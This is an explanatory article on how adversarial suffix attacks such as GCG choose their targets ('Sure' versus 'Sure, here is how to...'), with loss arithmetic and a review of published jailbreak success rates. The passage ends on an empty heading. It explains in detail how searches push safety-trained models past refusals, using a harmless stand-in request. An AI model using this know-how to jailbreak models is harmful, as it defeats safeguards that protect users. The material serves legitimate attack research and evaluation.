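# First-token targets and request-repeating targets in adversarial attacks on language models

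## What is a target, and why do attacks aim at the start of a reply?

Adversarial suffix attacks aim to make a safety-trained language model answer a request that it would normally decline. A program searches for a string, often one that looks like gibberish, and the attacker adds it to the end of the request. The search uses a score to compare strings. In most of these attacks, the score is based on a target, which is the opening words the attacker wants in the model's reply. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, set the pattern for many later attacks by using targets that agree to the request and repeat it. For a user who asks how to bake bread, the target would be "Sure, here is how to bake bread". Baking bread stands in for a harmful request in the examples below.

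### How a model writes a reply and learns to refuse

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) illustrate this in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, with the question of who wrote *The Origin of Species*. "Charles" is a likely first token of the answer, and once it has been added to the text, "Darwin" is a likely second. To produce a whole reply, the system picks a token, either the most probable one or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Each new token therefore depends on both the user's prompt and what the model has already written. Attacks on the start of a reply exploit the effect of earlier tokens on later ones.

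Such a model first learns to predict the next word in very large collections of text, and then to follow instructions. In the last stage, it learns from pairs of candidate replies, in which people have usually marked one as accepted and the other as rejected. If the request is harmful, the accepted reply is the one that declines. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes how the company's earlier production models judged the prompt, then either complied fully or refused. With GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI switched to training that penalises content that breaks its policies and otherwise rewards helpfulness, so a reply may offer general guidance and hold back the details. The first words of a reply from a model trained this way are probably a weaker guide to the rest. Suffix attacks were developed against models of the older type, whose refusals are easy to spot from the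 first few words.

### The suffix and the loss

The attacker leaves the request as it is and controls only the text after it, called the suffix. The model receives more than the user types, because the chat program adds the developer's standing instructions and markers that show whose turn it is. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* that the marker opening the model's turn always stands between the attacker's last token and the first token of the reply, so the attacker has to influence the reply without controlling the text immediately before it. Below, "prompt" means everything the model reads before it starts to reply, including the request and the suffix.

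The search measures its progress with a quantity called the loss:

L = −log p(target | prompt)

Here p(target | prompt) is the probability that the model, given the prompt, writes exactly the target at the start of its reply. If the model is certain to write the target, the loss is zero, and the loss grows as the target becomes less likely. Since the model produces one token at a time, the chain rule of probability splits the loss into one term for each token. For a target with tokens t₁ to tₙ and a prompt x:

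L = −log p(t₁ | x) − log p(t₂ | x, t₁) − … − log p(tₙ | x, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Suppose, as an invented example, that the target "Sure, here is how to bake bread" has eight tokens, counting the comma. The model would normally refuse, so it gives "Sure" a probability of only 0.001. Once "Sure" is in place, each of the other seven tokens has a probability of 0.9. With natural logarithms, the first token contributes about 6.9 to the loss and the other seven together contribute about 0.7, for a total of about 7.6. If a suffix raises the probability of "Sure" to 0.5 and changes nothing else, the loss falls to about 1.4, and the model writes the whole target roughly one time in four. Most of the original loss in this example comes from the first token, although in real targets it may be spread more evenly.

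Each term after the first is calculated as if the model had already written the earlier target tokens. The term for "bread" is the probability of "bread" after "Sure, here is how to bake", even if the model on its own would have started with "I cannot". This way of scoring is called teacher forcing. The name comes from training, where, as Jurafsky and Martin explain, the model always gets the correct preceding text instead of its own earlier guesses. Carlini and colleagues also used teacher forcing to score multi-token targets when they attacked models through images.

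Teacher forcing makes the loss quick to compute. The program feeds the prompt and the target through the model together and gets every term in a single pass, without generating any text. This adds no error to the sum, because the chain rule uses exactly these conditional probabilities. But individual terms can mislead, because a small loss on the later tokens matters only if the model first writes the earlier ones. In the invented example, seven of the eight terms are already very small before the attack begins, yet the model would still refuse 999 times in 1,000.

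### How the search lowers the loss

Zou and colleagues' search method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), changes the suffix one token at a time. Testing every possible token in every position would take far too long, so GCG first uses the gradient of the loss to estimate which replacement tokens at each position would lower the loss most. The estimate is rough because a gradient describes small continuous changes, whereas swapping a token is a jump. GCG therefore samples from the promising swaps, runs the model on each to find the true loss, keeps the swap with the lowest loss, and repeats the process from the new suffix. An older method, AutoPrompt, chose a single position in advance and tried replacements only there. In tests of whether each method could make Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, output an exact string, GCG succeeded on 88% of strings and AutoPrompt on 25%.

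Computing a gradient requires the model's weights, the numbers set by training. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes attackers who know the weights ("white-box") from those with minimal knowledge of the model ("black-box"), who may only be able to send it prompts and read its replies. GCG is a white-box method, and anyone can run it on a model with published weights. Keeping the weights private doesn't by itself protect a model, because a suffix found on one model sometimes works on another. Zou and colleagues searched on open models, tried several of the resulting suffixes on closed ones, and counted an attack as successful if any of them worked. They reported success on 86.6% of requests for GPT-3.5, 46.9% for GPT-4 and 2.1% for Claude 2. All three models are long out of date, but NIST still lists this route from open weights to closed systems.

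### Why the opening and not the whole answer

An attacker wants a complete answer but targets only its first eight tokens, partly because this takes less computation. Carlini and colleagues wanted models to produce text that a toxicity check would flag. Optimising for that directly would mean generating a long output token by token, then tracing the prompt's effect back through every step. They instead optimised for an output that begins with a chosen harmful string, which can be scored in a single pass through the model. They also observed that a model that began with harmful output would go on to produce more of it without further help from the attacker.

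The observation had exceptions. In fewer than ten of the cases Carlini and colleagues inspected by hand, their simple check may have misjudged the output. In one, Vicuna's output swore at the user and then added that this was only kidding. The bigger obstacle in 2023 was the search. The text attacks available to them succeeded at most 8% of the time against Vicuna. Their image attacks succeeded every time against the image-reading models they tested, because a program can adjust an image almost continuously. Researchers were therefore already using a short harmful opening as an objective before GCG provided a search strong enough to reach it through text.

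Zou and colleagues gave two further reasons against using a full answer as the target. First, a full answer prescribes one wording among many. There are many good ways to explain how to bake bread, and the model may be more likely to produce most of them than the one the attacker wrote. Second, a full answer fits only one request. They wanted a universal suffix, a single string that works on many requests, and a bread recipe doesn't help find one that also works on a question about cleaning a bicycle chain. An opening is easy to adapt to each request, as in "Sure, here is how to clean a bicycle chain". The attacker then adds up the losses for the different requests and searches for one suffix that lowers the total. Using a full answer as the target also requires the attacker to have that answer already, in which case they would have little need for the model.

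*AdvPrefix* (Zhu, Amos and colleagues, 2024) defines the ideal objective as maximising the total probability of every reply that would satisfy the attacker. Nobody can compute this total, because there are too many such replies to list. The probability of an opening is by definition the total probability of all replies that begin with it, so raising it raises the combined probability of many possible answers.

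Unfortunately for the attacker, it helps the bad continuations as well. The chance that a reply both opens with the target and fulfils the request is a product of two factors:

p(target | prompt) × p(the reply fulfils the request | prompt, target)

The loss measures the first factor but not the second. A suffix can raise the first while lowering the second, as in override, where the model agrees but does something other than what the request asked for.

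Attacks on openings thus assume that the second factor is high, so that a model that has agreed will usually go on to comply. Zou and colleagues offered this as an intuition, describing a "state" in which the agreeing reply is the most likely one. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) supplied much of the evidence for it in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They gave 330 harmful instructions to two safety-trained models. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and a Gemma 7B model began with "I am unable" in 96.7%.

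They then tested the versions of these models that had received no safety training, using prefilling, which means writing the start of the reply for the model and letting it continue. Without prefilling, this version of Llama-2 gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the instructions. When its reply had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure dropped to 2.1%, which made it look almost as safe as a safety-trained model.

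The reverse also held when Qi and colleagues prefilled the safety-trained models with the first tokens of a harmful answer. The share of harmful replies climbed quickly from near zero to over 50% as the number of prefilled tokens grew. They also found that, along harmful answers, the next-token probabilities of the trained and untrained models differed much more in the first few tokens than later on. They suggest this is because training hardly ever shows a model how to recover from a harmful start. People who write example refusals do not begin them with part of a harmful answer, and a model that has learned to refuse from the first word almost never produces such a beginning, so training rarely has one to correct.

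How far this holds depends on the training, and newer methods can affect later tokens in the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how strongly training suppresses each token of an unsafe reply, and compares a staged method with DPO, a common way of training on pairs of accepted and rejected replies. Between positions 20 and 100, the average suppression was 9.0 with the staged method and 3.3 with standard DPO. An agreeing opening should therefore help an attacker less against a model trained with the staged method.

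### When an attack counts as successful

Because the loss covers only the opening of the reply, researchers need a separate measure of whether an attack worked. They usually use the attack success rate, the share of requests for which a judge counts the attack as successful. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines the judge as a function that takes the reply and the original request and returns one or zero. The judge may be a group of people, another language model, or a simple rule that looks for certain phrases. It should compare the reply with the original request because a suffix may change what the prompt as a whole appears to ask for. Zou and colleagues counted a reply as a success if it made a "reasonable attempt" at the requested behaviour, and noted that deciding this may take human judgement.

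Success rates vary widely between models and between studies of the same model. *AnchorRep* (2026) reports that GCG, with a target beginning "Sure, here is", succeeded on 77% of requests against a Mistral model and 5% against Llama-3-8B. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, Zou and colleagues reported 56% with a separate suffix for each request, while Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, found 4.2% by one annotator's labels. The two studies used different set-ups and judges, so the gap doesn't show that the attack has become weaker.

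A single rate also doesn't show the different ways an attack can fail. Zhu and colleagues require a successful reply to be affirmative, complete and faithful, where faithful means on-topic, detailed and realistic. For the bread request, a successful reply agrees and then gives a recipe one could bake from. A failed attack may produce a refusal, an incomplete reply or an unfaithful one. An incomplete reply opens with agreement but then withdraws it or stops before answering, as when the model writes only "Sure, here is how to bake bread". An unfaithful reply also opens with agreement, but what follows is off-topic, unrealistic or mocking, such as a recipe that could not produce bread. Override counts as unfaithful, as when the model says "Sure" and then tells a joke about bakers. An incomplete or unfaithful reply may contain the target word for word, in which case the search has met the objective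 set by the loss even though the attack has failed.

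## Why can a first-token target be met by dropping the request?

An attacker who wants the model to agree could use the single word "Sure" as the target. People writing attacks by hand had already tried telling the model to begin its reply with "sure", which Zou and colleagues call only marginally successful. Zou and colleagues also decided against using "Sure" alone as the target of an automated search, because the search could find a suffix that produces the word by overriding the request. In their example, the suffix includes the phrase "Nevermind, tell me a joke". The model would probably write "Sure" and tell a joke, leaving the original request, such as how to bake bread, unanswered.

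The joke is a hypothetical example, and Zou and colleagues give no figure alongside it for how often a real search finds a prompt that drops the request. That depends on how well "Sure" predicts the rest of the reply, what the search measures, and whether changing the subject is easier than overcoming a refusal.

### What the argument assumes

"Sure" fits almost any agreeable reply. It can introduce a recipe, a joke or a translation. "Charles", as the first word of an answer about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, leaves far less doubt about what comes next. The probability of "Sure" is the sum of two parts:

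p("Sure" | prompt) = p("Sure", then an answer to the request | prompt) + p("Sure", then anything else | prompt)

The attacker wants the first part to grow, but the loss falls whichever part grows.

The request is still in the prompt, but no step of the search checks whether the reply answers it, because checking would be slow. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (2026), which includes a suffix attack on models with extra protection against misuse, notes that a full reply is needed to tell whether the model refuses, and that generating one for every candidate is impractical. Its attack instead adds up the first-token probabilities of a fixed set of refusal openings, such as "Sorry". A joke suffix would do well on this measure too. It would do badly on the other part of the score, the average log-probability of the tokens in an actual answer to the request,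 but the attacker must already have an answer to use that part.

In *Coercing LLMs to Do and Reveal (Almost) Anything*, Geiping, Stein and colleagues (2024) searched for prompts that would make a list of stock refusals unlikely, hoping that Llama-2 would then answer harmful requests. Llama-2 tended to switch to mock-Shakespearean English instead, with replies such as "Verily, I say unto thee, it is impossible for me to promote...". No refusal on the list was worded like that, so the loss was low even though the model was still refusing. This isn't override, because the model was still responding to the original request, but it shows that a search can lower the loss without achieving the attacker's purpose.

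The remaining assumption is that changing the task can be easier than overcoming a refusal. A suffix that keeps the request has to work against the model's safety training, while one that asks for a joke instead benefits from its training to follow instructions. Because the suffix follows the request in the same user message, it also looks like an ordinary change of mind, as in "How do I bake bread? Never mind, tell me a joke."

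How much dropping the request helps will vary between models. If a model has had little safety training, "Sure" may already be quite likely with the request in place, so changing the subject helps the search very little. The search also has to find a suffix that changes the subject. A program that swaps individual tokens is unlikely to produce a tidy English sentence, but it may not need one. Geiping and colleagues noticed that the strings their searches produced often contained words describing the desired task and instructing the model to do it, sometimes misspelt or in another language. They saw no evidence that an attack needs such words, but a search can evidently produce something that works as an instruction without reading like one.

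### The bread example

Suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse baking questions, and a user asks it how to bake bread. Without a suffix, "Sure" again has a probability of 0.001 (all numbers in this example are invented). The search finds two suffixes. Suffix A asks for a joke instead and raises the probability of "Sure" to 0.8. Suffix B keeps the request and raises it to 0.3. After "Sure", the model gives a bread recipe 1% of the time with A and 90% of the time with B.

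| | Suffix A (joke) | Suffix B (bread) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Sure" | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| First-token loss | 0.22 | 1.20 |
| Probability of a recipe after "Sure" | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| Probability of "Sure" and a recipe | 0.008 | 0.27 |

The search keeps A because its loss is lower, although B is more than 30 times as likely to produce a recipe. B is the one worth improving, even though with B the model still starts with something other than "Sure" 70% of the time.

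Further searching is unlikely to correct the mistake. The next round starts from A and tries replacing its tokens. A replacement that weakened the instruction to tell a joke would make the model more likely to address the bread question and refuse it. "Sure" would then become less likely, so the search would probably choose a different replacement. A replacement that strengthened the instruction might raise the probability of "Sure" from 0.8 to 0.95, which would reduce the loss from 0.22 to 0.05 without bringing the user any closer to a recipe.

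Even here, the search could find a suffix that keeps the request. If that suffix gave "Sure" a probability of 0.9, the loss would be 0.11, and it would beat A. A low first-token loss is possible whether the suffix keeps or overrides the request. Which kind of suffix the attacker gets depends on what the search finds first and how firmly the model refuses.

The problem may be worse when the attacker wants one suffix for many requests. "Never mind, tell me a joke" works equally well after a question about bread or one about bicycle chains. A suffix that keeps the request has to overcome a separate refusal each time, and some refusals will be firmer than others. The joke suffix is therefore likely to have a lower total first-token loss across the requests.

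### Replacing the request on purpose

Some attackers want the model to ignore what the user asked. Geiping and colleagues built several attacks of this kind, mostly against Llama-2-7B-Chat and mostly with GCG.

In one attack, Geiping and colleagues searched for strings that would make a chat model start its reply with the special token that marks the reply's end. The loss has the same form as for "Sure", with this token as the target instead. They sampled ordinary instructions from a public dataset during the search so that the string would work after any of them. The search found 16-token strings that did this. When one of these strings followed a request to divide 20 by 3 and explain the answer, the model ended its reply without writing anything. The attack fully met its one-token target even though the model dropped the request.

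In another attack, the user asks the model to translate a Chinese passage, which is a meaningless string of characters that the search assembled. The target is a web link. The model replies with the link and a polite thank-you instead of a translation. Geiping and colleagues also found strings that made Llama-2 refuse whatever request came before them.

A target can also leave the rest of the reply almost entirely open. To make a model waste computing time, Geiping and colleagues used a greeting repeated 24 times as the target. The average reply grew from 128 tokens to 6,019, but the model produced gibberish, which the target neither included nor ruled out, instead of continuing to repeat the greeting.

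These attacks show that a fairly short string can make a model ignore a request that is still in its prompt, and that a search can find such a string when the target doesn't mention the request. They are weaker evidence that a search would find one by accident. An empty reply or a bare link doesn't answer the user's request, so the search could reach those targets only by making the model ignore it. A search with "Sure" as its target can succeed whether or not the model ignores the request.

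### Off-topic replies from Gemma-7B

*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) comes closest to measuring accidental override. Its search was simpler than GCG and used no gradients. It changed a few neighbouring tokens of the suffix at random and kept the change if "Sure" became more likely as the first token of the reply. The suffix followed a fixed, hand-written prompt that contained the request and asked the model to restate it and stick to it.

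To choose a suffix length, they ran the search on Google's Gemma-7B with several lengths, for 1,000 steps each, and plotted the average log-probability of "Sure" and the attack success rate for each length. GPT-4 judged the replies on a scale from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as success. Its instructions assigned a 1 to replies irrelevant to the task, so a joke would have counted as a failure.

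Suffixes of 25 tokens did best on both measures. Longer suffixes made "Sure" less likely on average, even though they give the search more to adjust. Andriushchenko and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of searching over so many tokens. They also found that very long suffixes, for example of 60 tokens, often led the model to start with "Sure", as intended, but then answer an unrelated request with something the judge didn't consider harmful. In the plot, the 60-token suffixes had the lowest success rate, even though at least one other length gave "Sure" a lower average log-probability.

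We would expect this if the long suffixes were displacing the request, but the plot alone doesn't prove it, because an average log-probability can be misleading. Suppose one suffix length gives "Sure" a probability of 0.9 on nine requests and one in a million on the tenth, while another gives it 0.3 on all ten. The average log-probability is about −1.5 in the first case and −1.2 in the second. The first length has the worse average but would probably succeed on more requests, even though no suffix is overriding a request. Andriushchenko and colleagues say that the plot only partly confirms the problem. The stronger evidence is that they read the replies and found them off-topic, but they don't say how many were.

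It is also unclear whether the search caused the drift. Sixty tokens of near-gibberish after a request might distract a small model even without being optimised. A test with random suffixes of the same length would help separate the two explanations, but the appendix describing the experiment doesn't include one. Either way, the first-token loss didn't show that the replies had gone off-topic. A first-token target doesn't always lead to override, though. The full attack on Gemma-7B also targeted "Sure" and reached a 100% success rate with the same judge.

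### Is the first token enough for images?

Zou and colleagues mention an apparent exception in attacks through images. They cite earlier work by Carlini and colleagues, which found that specifying only the first target token was often enough. They add that an image gives the attacker more to adjust, so the optimisation can go further than it can with text.

Carlini and colleagues don't plainly say this in the cited paper, either in its current text or in the first version, which they released in June 2023, a month before Zou and colleagues' paper. Carlini and Nasr co-wrote both papers, so the remark may draw on experience that the earlier one left out. In the first version, the text attacks targeted one to three tokens of toxic language, and the image attacks took their targets from the same collection of toxic phrases. An attack succeeded if the chosen toxic words appeared anywhere in the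 reply.

Override can't make these attacks fail, because the target is itself the harmful content and an attack succeeds by definition once the model writes it, whatever comes next. The user's side of the conversation was also harmless in these tests, so there was no harmful request to drop. "Sure", by contrast, is harmless in itself and valuable to an attacker only for what follows. The 100% success rate of the image attacks shows that an image can force a model to write a few chosen words, but not that a model forced to write "Sure" would go on to answer.

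Carlini and colleagues also include some longer samples that come closer to what Zou and colleagues had in mind. When a user asked for a vile letter to a neighbour, the model wrote a polite complaint if the image was ordinary and a stream of abuse if it was adversarial. When the user asked for a description of an adversarial picture, the model described it, but insultingly. In both cases the image changed the tone but not the task. However, the paper gives only a handful of these examples and doesn't state which target produced each one.

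The extra freedom that an image offers explains why a target is easier to reach, but not why the reply should stay on topic. That freedom could just as well help an attacker replace the request. In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023) trained a single image to make a model reply with one fixed sentence, an advertisement for a website, whatever the user had written. They tested it on 1,000 instructions not used in training. With no limit on how the image could look, the model gave exactly that sentence every time. The best text suffix, made with GCG, produced the exact sentence for 13.5% of instructions. That figure understates the suffix's effect, since most of the other replies contained the sentence followed by extra tokens. Even so, overriding the request was easier with the image than with text.

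Loosening the limits on an adversarial image can even make the attack less successful. Bailey and colleagues also trained images to make the model answer harmful requests, this time with targets that restated the request. At three of the limits they tried, images that had to stay fairly close to an ordinary picture succeeded on 90% to 92% of requests, compared with 64% for images with no such limit. After looking at the failures, they suspected that the model had learned to reproduce the target exactly "without actually answering the user's query". Since these targets did mention the request, the problem isn't confined to first-token targets.

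In a later image attack, Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs*, trained one image per model to make the model begin every reply with "Sure, here it is". This target is longer than a single token, but it doesn't mention the request and could introduce harmless content as easily as harmful content. On a set of harmful questions, the share of unsafe replies ranged from 20.5% to 48.3% across four models, compared with 1.9% to 18.5% without an attack. A harmless change of subject would not have counted as unsafe, so a target that omits the request evidently doesn't always lead to one. But the judge was given only the reply, not the question, and would have counted an unsafe reply to some other question as a success. The figures therefore don't show how often the models answered what the user had asked.

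Rahmatullaev and colleagues also tried prefilling the reply with the same phrase, without the adversarial image. If the image only made the model start with "Sure, here it is", it should have done about as well as prefilling. On the Llama model it did better, with 48.3% unsafe replies against 14.7% for prefilling. On Microsoft's Phi model it did worse, with 20.5% against 40.1%, even though the researchers report that their images made models start with the phrase consistently. The images therefore seem to have also affected what came after the phrase, making unsafe replies more likely than with prefilling on Llama and less likely on Phi. The loss covered only the phrase, so the attacker could not have used it to predict which effect to expect.

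## How does repeating the request in the target prevent this?

To prevent override, Zou and colleagues chose a target that repeats the request, such as "Sure, here is how to bake bread". They report that this kind of target worked best for getting the behaviour the prompt requests. In principle, it works because a model that is about to tell a joke is unlikely to introduce a bread recipe first.

### The bread example with a longer target

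In the bread example, suffix A changes the request to one for a joke, and "Sure" has a probability of 0.8. Suffix B keeps the request, and "Sure" has a probability of 0.3. With the longer target, the loss also includes the words after "Sure". Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the probability of continuing with ", here is how to bake bread" is 0.0001 under A and 0.7 under B.

| | Suffix A (joke) | Suffix B (bread) |
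|---|---|---|
| Loss from "Sure" | 0.22 | 1.20 |
| Loss from the words after "Sure" | 9.21 | 0.36 |
| Total loss | 9.43 | 1.56 |
| Probability of the whole target | 0.00008 | 0.21 |

The search now keeps suffix B. Suffix A still does better on the first token by about 1, but it does worse on the remaining tokens by almost 9.

This result doesn't depend on the exact figure of 0.0001. B produces the whole target with probability 0.21, so A could have a lower loss only if the words after "Sure" had a probability above 0.21/0.8, or about 0.26. The model would have to announce a bread recipe more than a quarter of the time after agreeing to tell a joke. Even if 0.0001 were too low by a factor of 1,000, A's total loss would be 2.53, which is still higher than B's.

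The joke suffix also gives this target a higher loss (9.43) than using no suffix, which gave about 7.6 in the first invented example. A search that started from the joke suffix would therefore tend to move away from it. Suppose that swapping one token weakens the instruction to tell a joke, so that the probability of "Sure" falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and the probability of the rest of the target rises from 0.0001 to 0.01. A search for "Sure" alone would probably reject this swap, but with the longer target the loss drops from 9.43 to 5.52.

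### Which words make the difference

The words ", here is" in the longer target fit a joke as well as a recipe. Suppose the model writes them after "Sure" with probability 0.5 under A and 0.8 under B. The three possible targets compare as follows.

| Target | Loss with A (joke) | Loss with B (bread) | Suffix the search keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.22 | 1.20 | A |
| "Sure, here is" | 0.92 | 1.43 | A |
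| "Sure, here is how to bake bread" | 9.43 | 1.56 | B |

The target "Sure, here is" still favours the joke, because "Sure, here is a joke" is a natural reply. A longer target helps only if the added words depend on the request.

Which of the remaining words raises the loss depends on the new request in the suffix. If the new request is for a joke, "how" is already unlikely. If it is for instructions on boiling an egg, "Sure, here is how to" still fits, and only "bake bread" raises the loss. Only the words that name the original task can rule out a switch to another how-to question.

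Teacher forcing complicates this a little. The bread question is still in the prompt, and the program supplies "Sure, here is how to" before it scores "bake". Even with the joke suffix, the model might then assign "bake bread" a fairly high probability, since the only how-to question in the prompt is about bread. In that case, nearly all of the extra loss would come from "how". The total loss would still be correct, because it reflects the probability of writing the whole phrase, but a low loss on "bake bread" alone wouldn't show that the suffix had kept the request.

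In *AmpleGCG*, Liao and Sun (2024) examined a request-repeating target token by token on Llama-2-7B-Chat. They took suffixes that had reached a low loss during a GCG search but had failed to get an answer, and used teacher forcing to check how highly the model ranked each target token among all possible tokens. From the second position on, the target tokens ranked at or near the top. The first token ranked far lower, and the model tended to open with a refusal such as "Sorry". The restated request therefore added almost nothing to the loss once "Sure" was in place.

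We would expect this of suffixes that keep the request. The restatement should have a low loss with those suffixes and a high loss with suffixes that drop the request. However, we can't confirm the high loss from Liao and Sun's sample, because a suffix with a high loss would not have been in it.

The loss can be low even when the model is about to refuse if it is averaged over the target's tokens. Suppose "Sure" has a probability of 0.05 and the other seven tokens are certain. The average loss is only 0.37, even though the model would open with something else 19 times in 20. *Don't Say No* (2024) describes this pattern, in which the first tokens carry a disproportionate share of the loss while the average stays fairly low. The total loss, 3.0 in this example, is harder to misread. If it is below 0.69, the whole target and each token in it have probabilities above one half, so a model that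 always picks the most probable token will write the target. Averaging doesn't change which suffix the search prefers for a given target, but it can make an attack look closer to success than it is. Liao and Sun gave the first few tokens more weight in the search, but this didn't get rid of the failures.

### One suffix for many requests

In a search for a universal suffix, each request has its own target, so the bread question and the bicycle question have different ones. *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) still uses this design, defining the target as a function of the request and averaging the loss over all the requests in the search.

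Using a separate target for each request should make override harder still. With a single request, a suffix can supply the subject itself while changing the task. For example, it could tell the model to forget the question and write a poem that opens with "Sure, here is how to bake bread". The model might well produce the target, but the user would get a poem. The same suffix would do badly on the bicycle question because the model would still open with the line about bread. If its loss were 0.3 on bread and 9 on bicycles, its total would be 9.3, compared with 3.12 for a suffix with a loss of 1.56 on each. One fixed subject can't match every target, so to lower all the losses together, the suffix has to let the model take the subject from the request.

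This argument is an inference from how the loss works, and neither Zou and colleagues nor *Breadth Beats Depth* makes it. But one of Zou and colleagues' experiments supports part of it. They searched for a suffix on 25 requests and then tried it on 100 others, where it succeeded on 98% with Vicuna-7B and 84% with Llama-2-7B-Chat. A short fixed string can't name the subjects of 100 requests that weren't used in the search, so the models must have taken the subjects from the prompts, which means they were still responding to the requests. It is less clear whether the target caused this, because Zou and colleagues didn't run the same search with "Sure" as the target for every request.

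If searches on a single request often found loopholes like the poem, universal suffixes might also do better than individual ones. The evidence is mixed. On Llama-2, Zou and colleagues' universal suffix succeeded on 88% of the requests used in the search, while separate suffixes succeeded on 56%. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis (2026), in *Sockpuppetting*, also found universal suffixes more successful with their own version of GCG, and suggest that a search on one request may somehow overfit to it. But when Liao and Sun reran GCG on 30 requests, the two kinds of suffix tied at 93% on Vicuna and were close on Llama-2, at 20% for individual suffixes and 23% for the universal one. In their test with 100 requests, the universal suffix did much better on Llama-2 (39% against 1%) and worse on Vicuna (84% against 96%). The Llama-2 comparison is biased against individual suffixes because Liao and Sun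 deliberately included 56 requests on which individual searches against that model had already failed. None of these researchers checked whether the failed individual suffixes had changed the task.

### What a request-repeating target can miss

A suffix can satisfy all of these targets without getting the model to answer any of the requests. It only has to make the model repeat the request after "Sure, here is". The same instruction works whether the user asks about bread or bicycle chains, so using many requests doesn't rule it out.

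Zou and colleagues print a fragment of one suffix their search found. It contains an instruction to reiterate the first sentence and put "Sure" by it, which they say roughly corresponds to their objective. A search can therefore discover an instruction to echo, but they don't show what the model wrote in response.

In the bread example, suppose suffix D tells the model to repeat the question in this way and gives the whole target a probability of 0.9. The search keeps D over B because D's loss is 0.11 and B's is 1.56. But suppose the model goes on from the target to a recipe 5% of the time with D and 95% of the time with B. D then produces the target and a recipe about 4.5% of the time, compared with about 20% for B.

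The figure of 5% may be too pessimistic about the attacker's chances. A model that has repeated the request is in much the same position as one whose reply an attacker has prefilled, and Qi and colleagues found that prefilling a few tokens of a harmful answer was often enough to get the rest. Repeating the request could therefore lead to an answer in a model whose safety training mostly affects the first words. Other models may repeat the request and then refuse, which gives the same loss as answering. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) reports that models often repeat an agreeing opening and then refuse.

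The longer target can also penalize suffixes that get the model to answer. A reply that starts "To bake bread, mix the flour and water" answers the question but doesn't match the target. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis noticed that none of the three models they tested naturally began replies with "Sure", even when the request was innocuous. For such models, some of the loss comes from the mismatch with their usual style and has little to do with refusal. *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2024) describes "Sure, here is" plus a rephrased request as the usual target, and calls this single template ineffective at producing the harmful content.

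As a result, the suffix with the lowest loss may not be the best one, even when the target repeats the request. Liao and Sun tested this on Llama-2 by keeping every candidate GCG tried for each of 30 requests. The lowest-loss suffix succeeded on 20% of the requests, but 77% of the requests had at least one candidate that succeeded. Thousands of attempts at each request naturally raise the second figure, but an average of more than 12,000 different candidates counted as successes for each request the attack broke, so the gain doesn't come from one or two chance successes. Lower-loss suffixes were more likely to succeed in the case they plotted, but many with a higher loss also worked.

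Dotsinski and Eustratiadis offer two explanations of how the target works. The first is that the suffix makes the model write the phrase, and the model then tends to stay consistent with it and comply. The second is that the probability of the phrase indicates how inclined the model is to comply, whether or not it writes those words. They suspect that both are partly right, and point out that attacks sometimes succeed although the model never produces the exact target. Naming the request should help in both cases. If writing the phrase causes what follows, naming the request steers the model towards answering the bread question. If the probability is only an indicator, it indicates how inclined the model is to answer that question, whereas the probability of "Sure" would also rise if the model were about to tell a joke.

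### The results on Vicuna

Zou and colleagues' two best-known results on Vicuna-7B, 99 out of 100 and 88 out of 100, come from different tasks. Only the task with the 99 out of 100 result involves a request that the model could ignore.

In the behaviours task, the prompt contained a harmful instruction followed by the suffix, and the search target restated the instruction. Any reasonable attempt at the instruction counted as a success. In the strings task, the attacker wanted the model to output one particular harmful text, between 3 and 44 tokens long, and only an exact match counted. The searched tokens made up the user's entire message, so there was no request to keep or override, and the target was the entire text the attacker wanted.

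The table gives the percentage of successes on 100 items in each task, with a separate search for each item. GBDA, PEZ and AutoPrompt are older search methods.

| Method | Vicuna-7B, behaviours | Vicuna-7B, exact strings | Llama-2-7B-Chat, behaviours | Llama-2-7B-Chat, exact strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PEZ | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AutoPrompt | 95 | 25 | 45 | 3 |
| GCG | 99 | 88 | 56 | 57 |

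The behaviours results are evidence about override, because a joke would not count as a reasonable attempt at the instruction. In the Vicuna runs, 99 of 100 attempts succeeded, so override can't have been common. The strings results show how precisely each method can control a model's output, which has no bearing on override.

But Vicuna was easy to attack. AutoPrompt matched only a quarter of the strings exactly and still succeeded on 95 of the 100 behaviours. The strings are harder targets than an agreeing opening, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but evidently an attacker didn't need GCG's precision to get answers from this model. Attacks using a worse target might also have succeeded often. A difference between targets would be easier to see on Llama-2, where GCG failed on 44 of the 100 behaviours. The published rates don't separate refusals from replies that agreed and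 then went off-topic.

The attack has been less successful on more recent models. *ECHO* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ran GCG on the 520 behaviours in the same benchmark and used an automatic classifier to judge the replies. GCG succeeded on 46.4% with Qwen2.5-7B, 30.0% with Llama-3.1-8B and 0.8% with Gemma-3-12B. *ECHO* also reports that Llama-3.1 opened many replies in the "Sure, here is" style but stayed evasive afterwards, so the search may have reached its target in some of the attacks counted as failures.

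### The missing comparison

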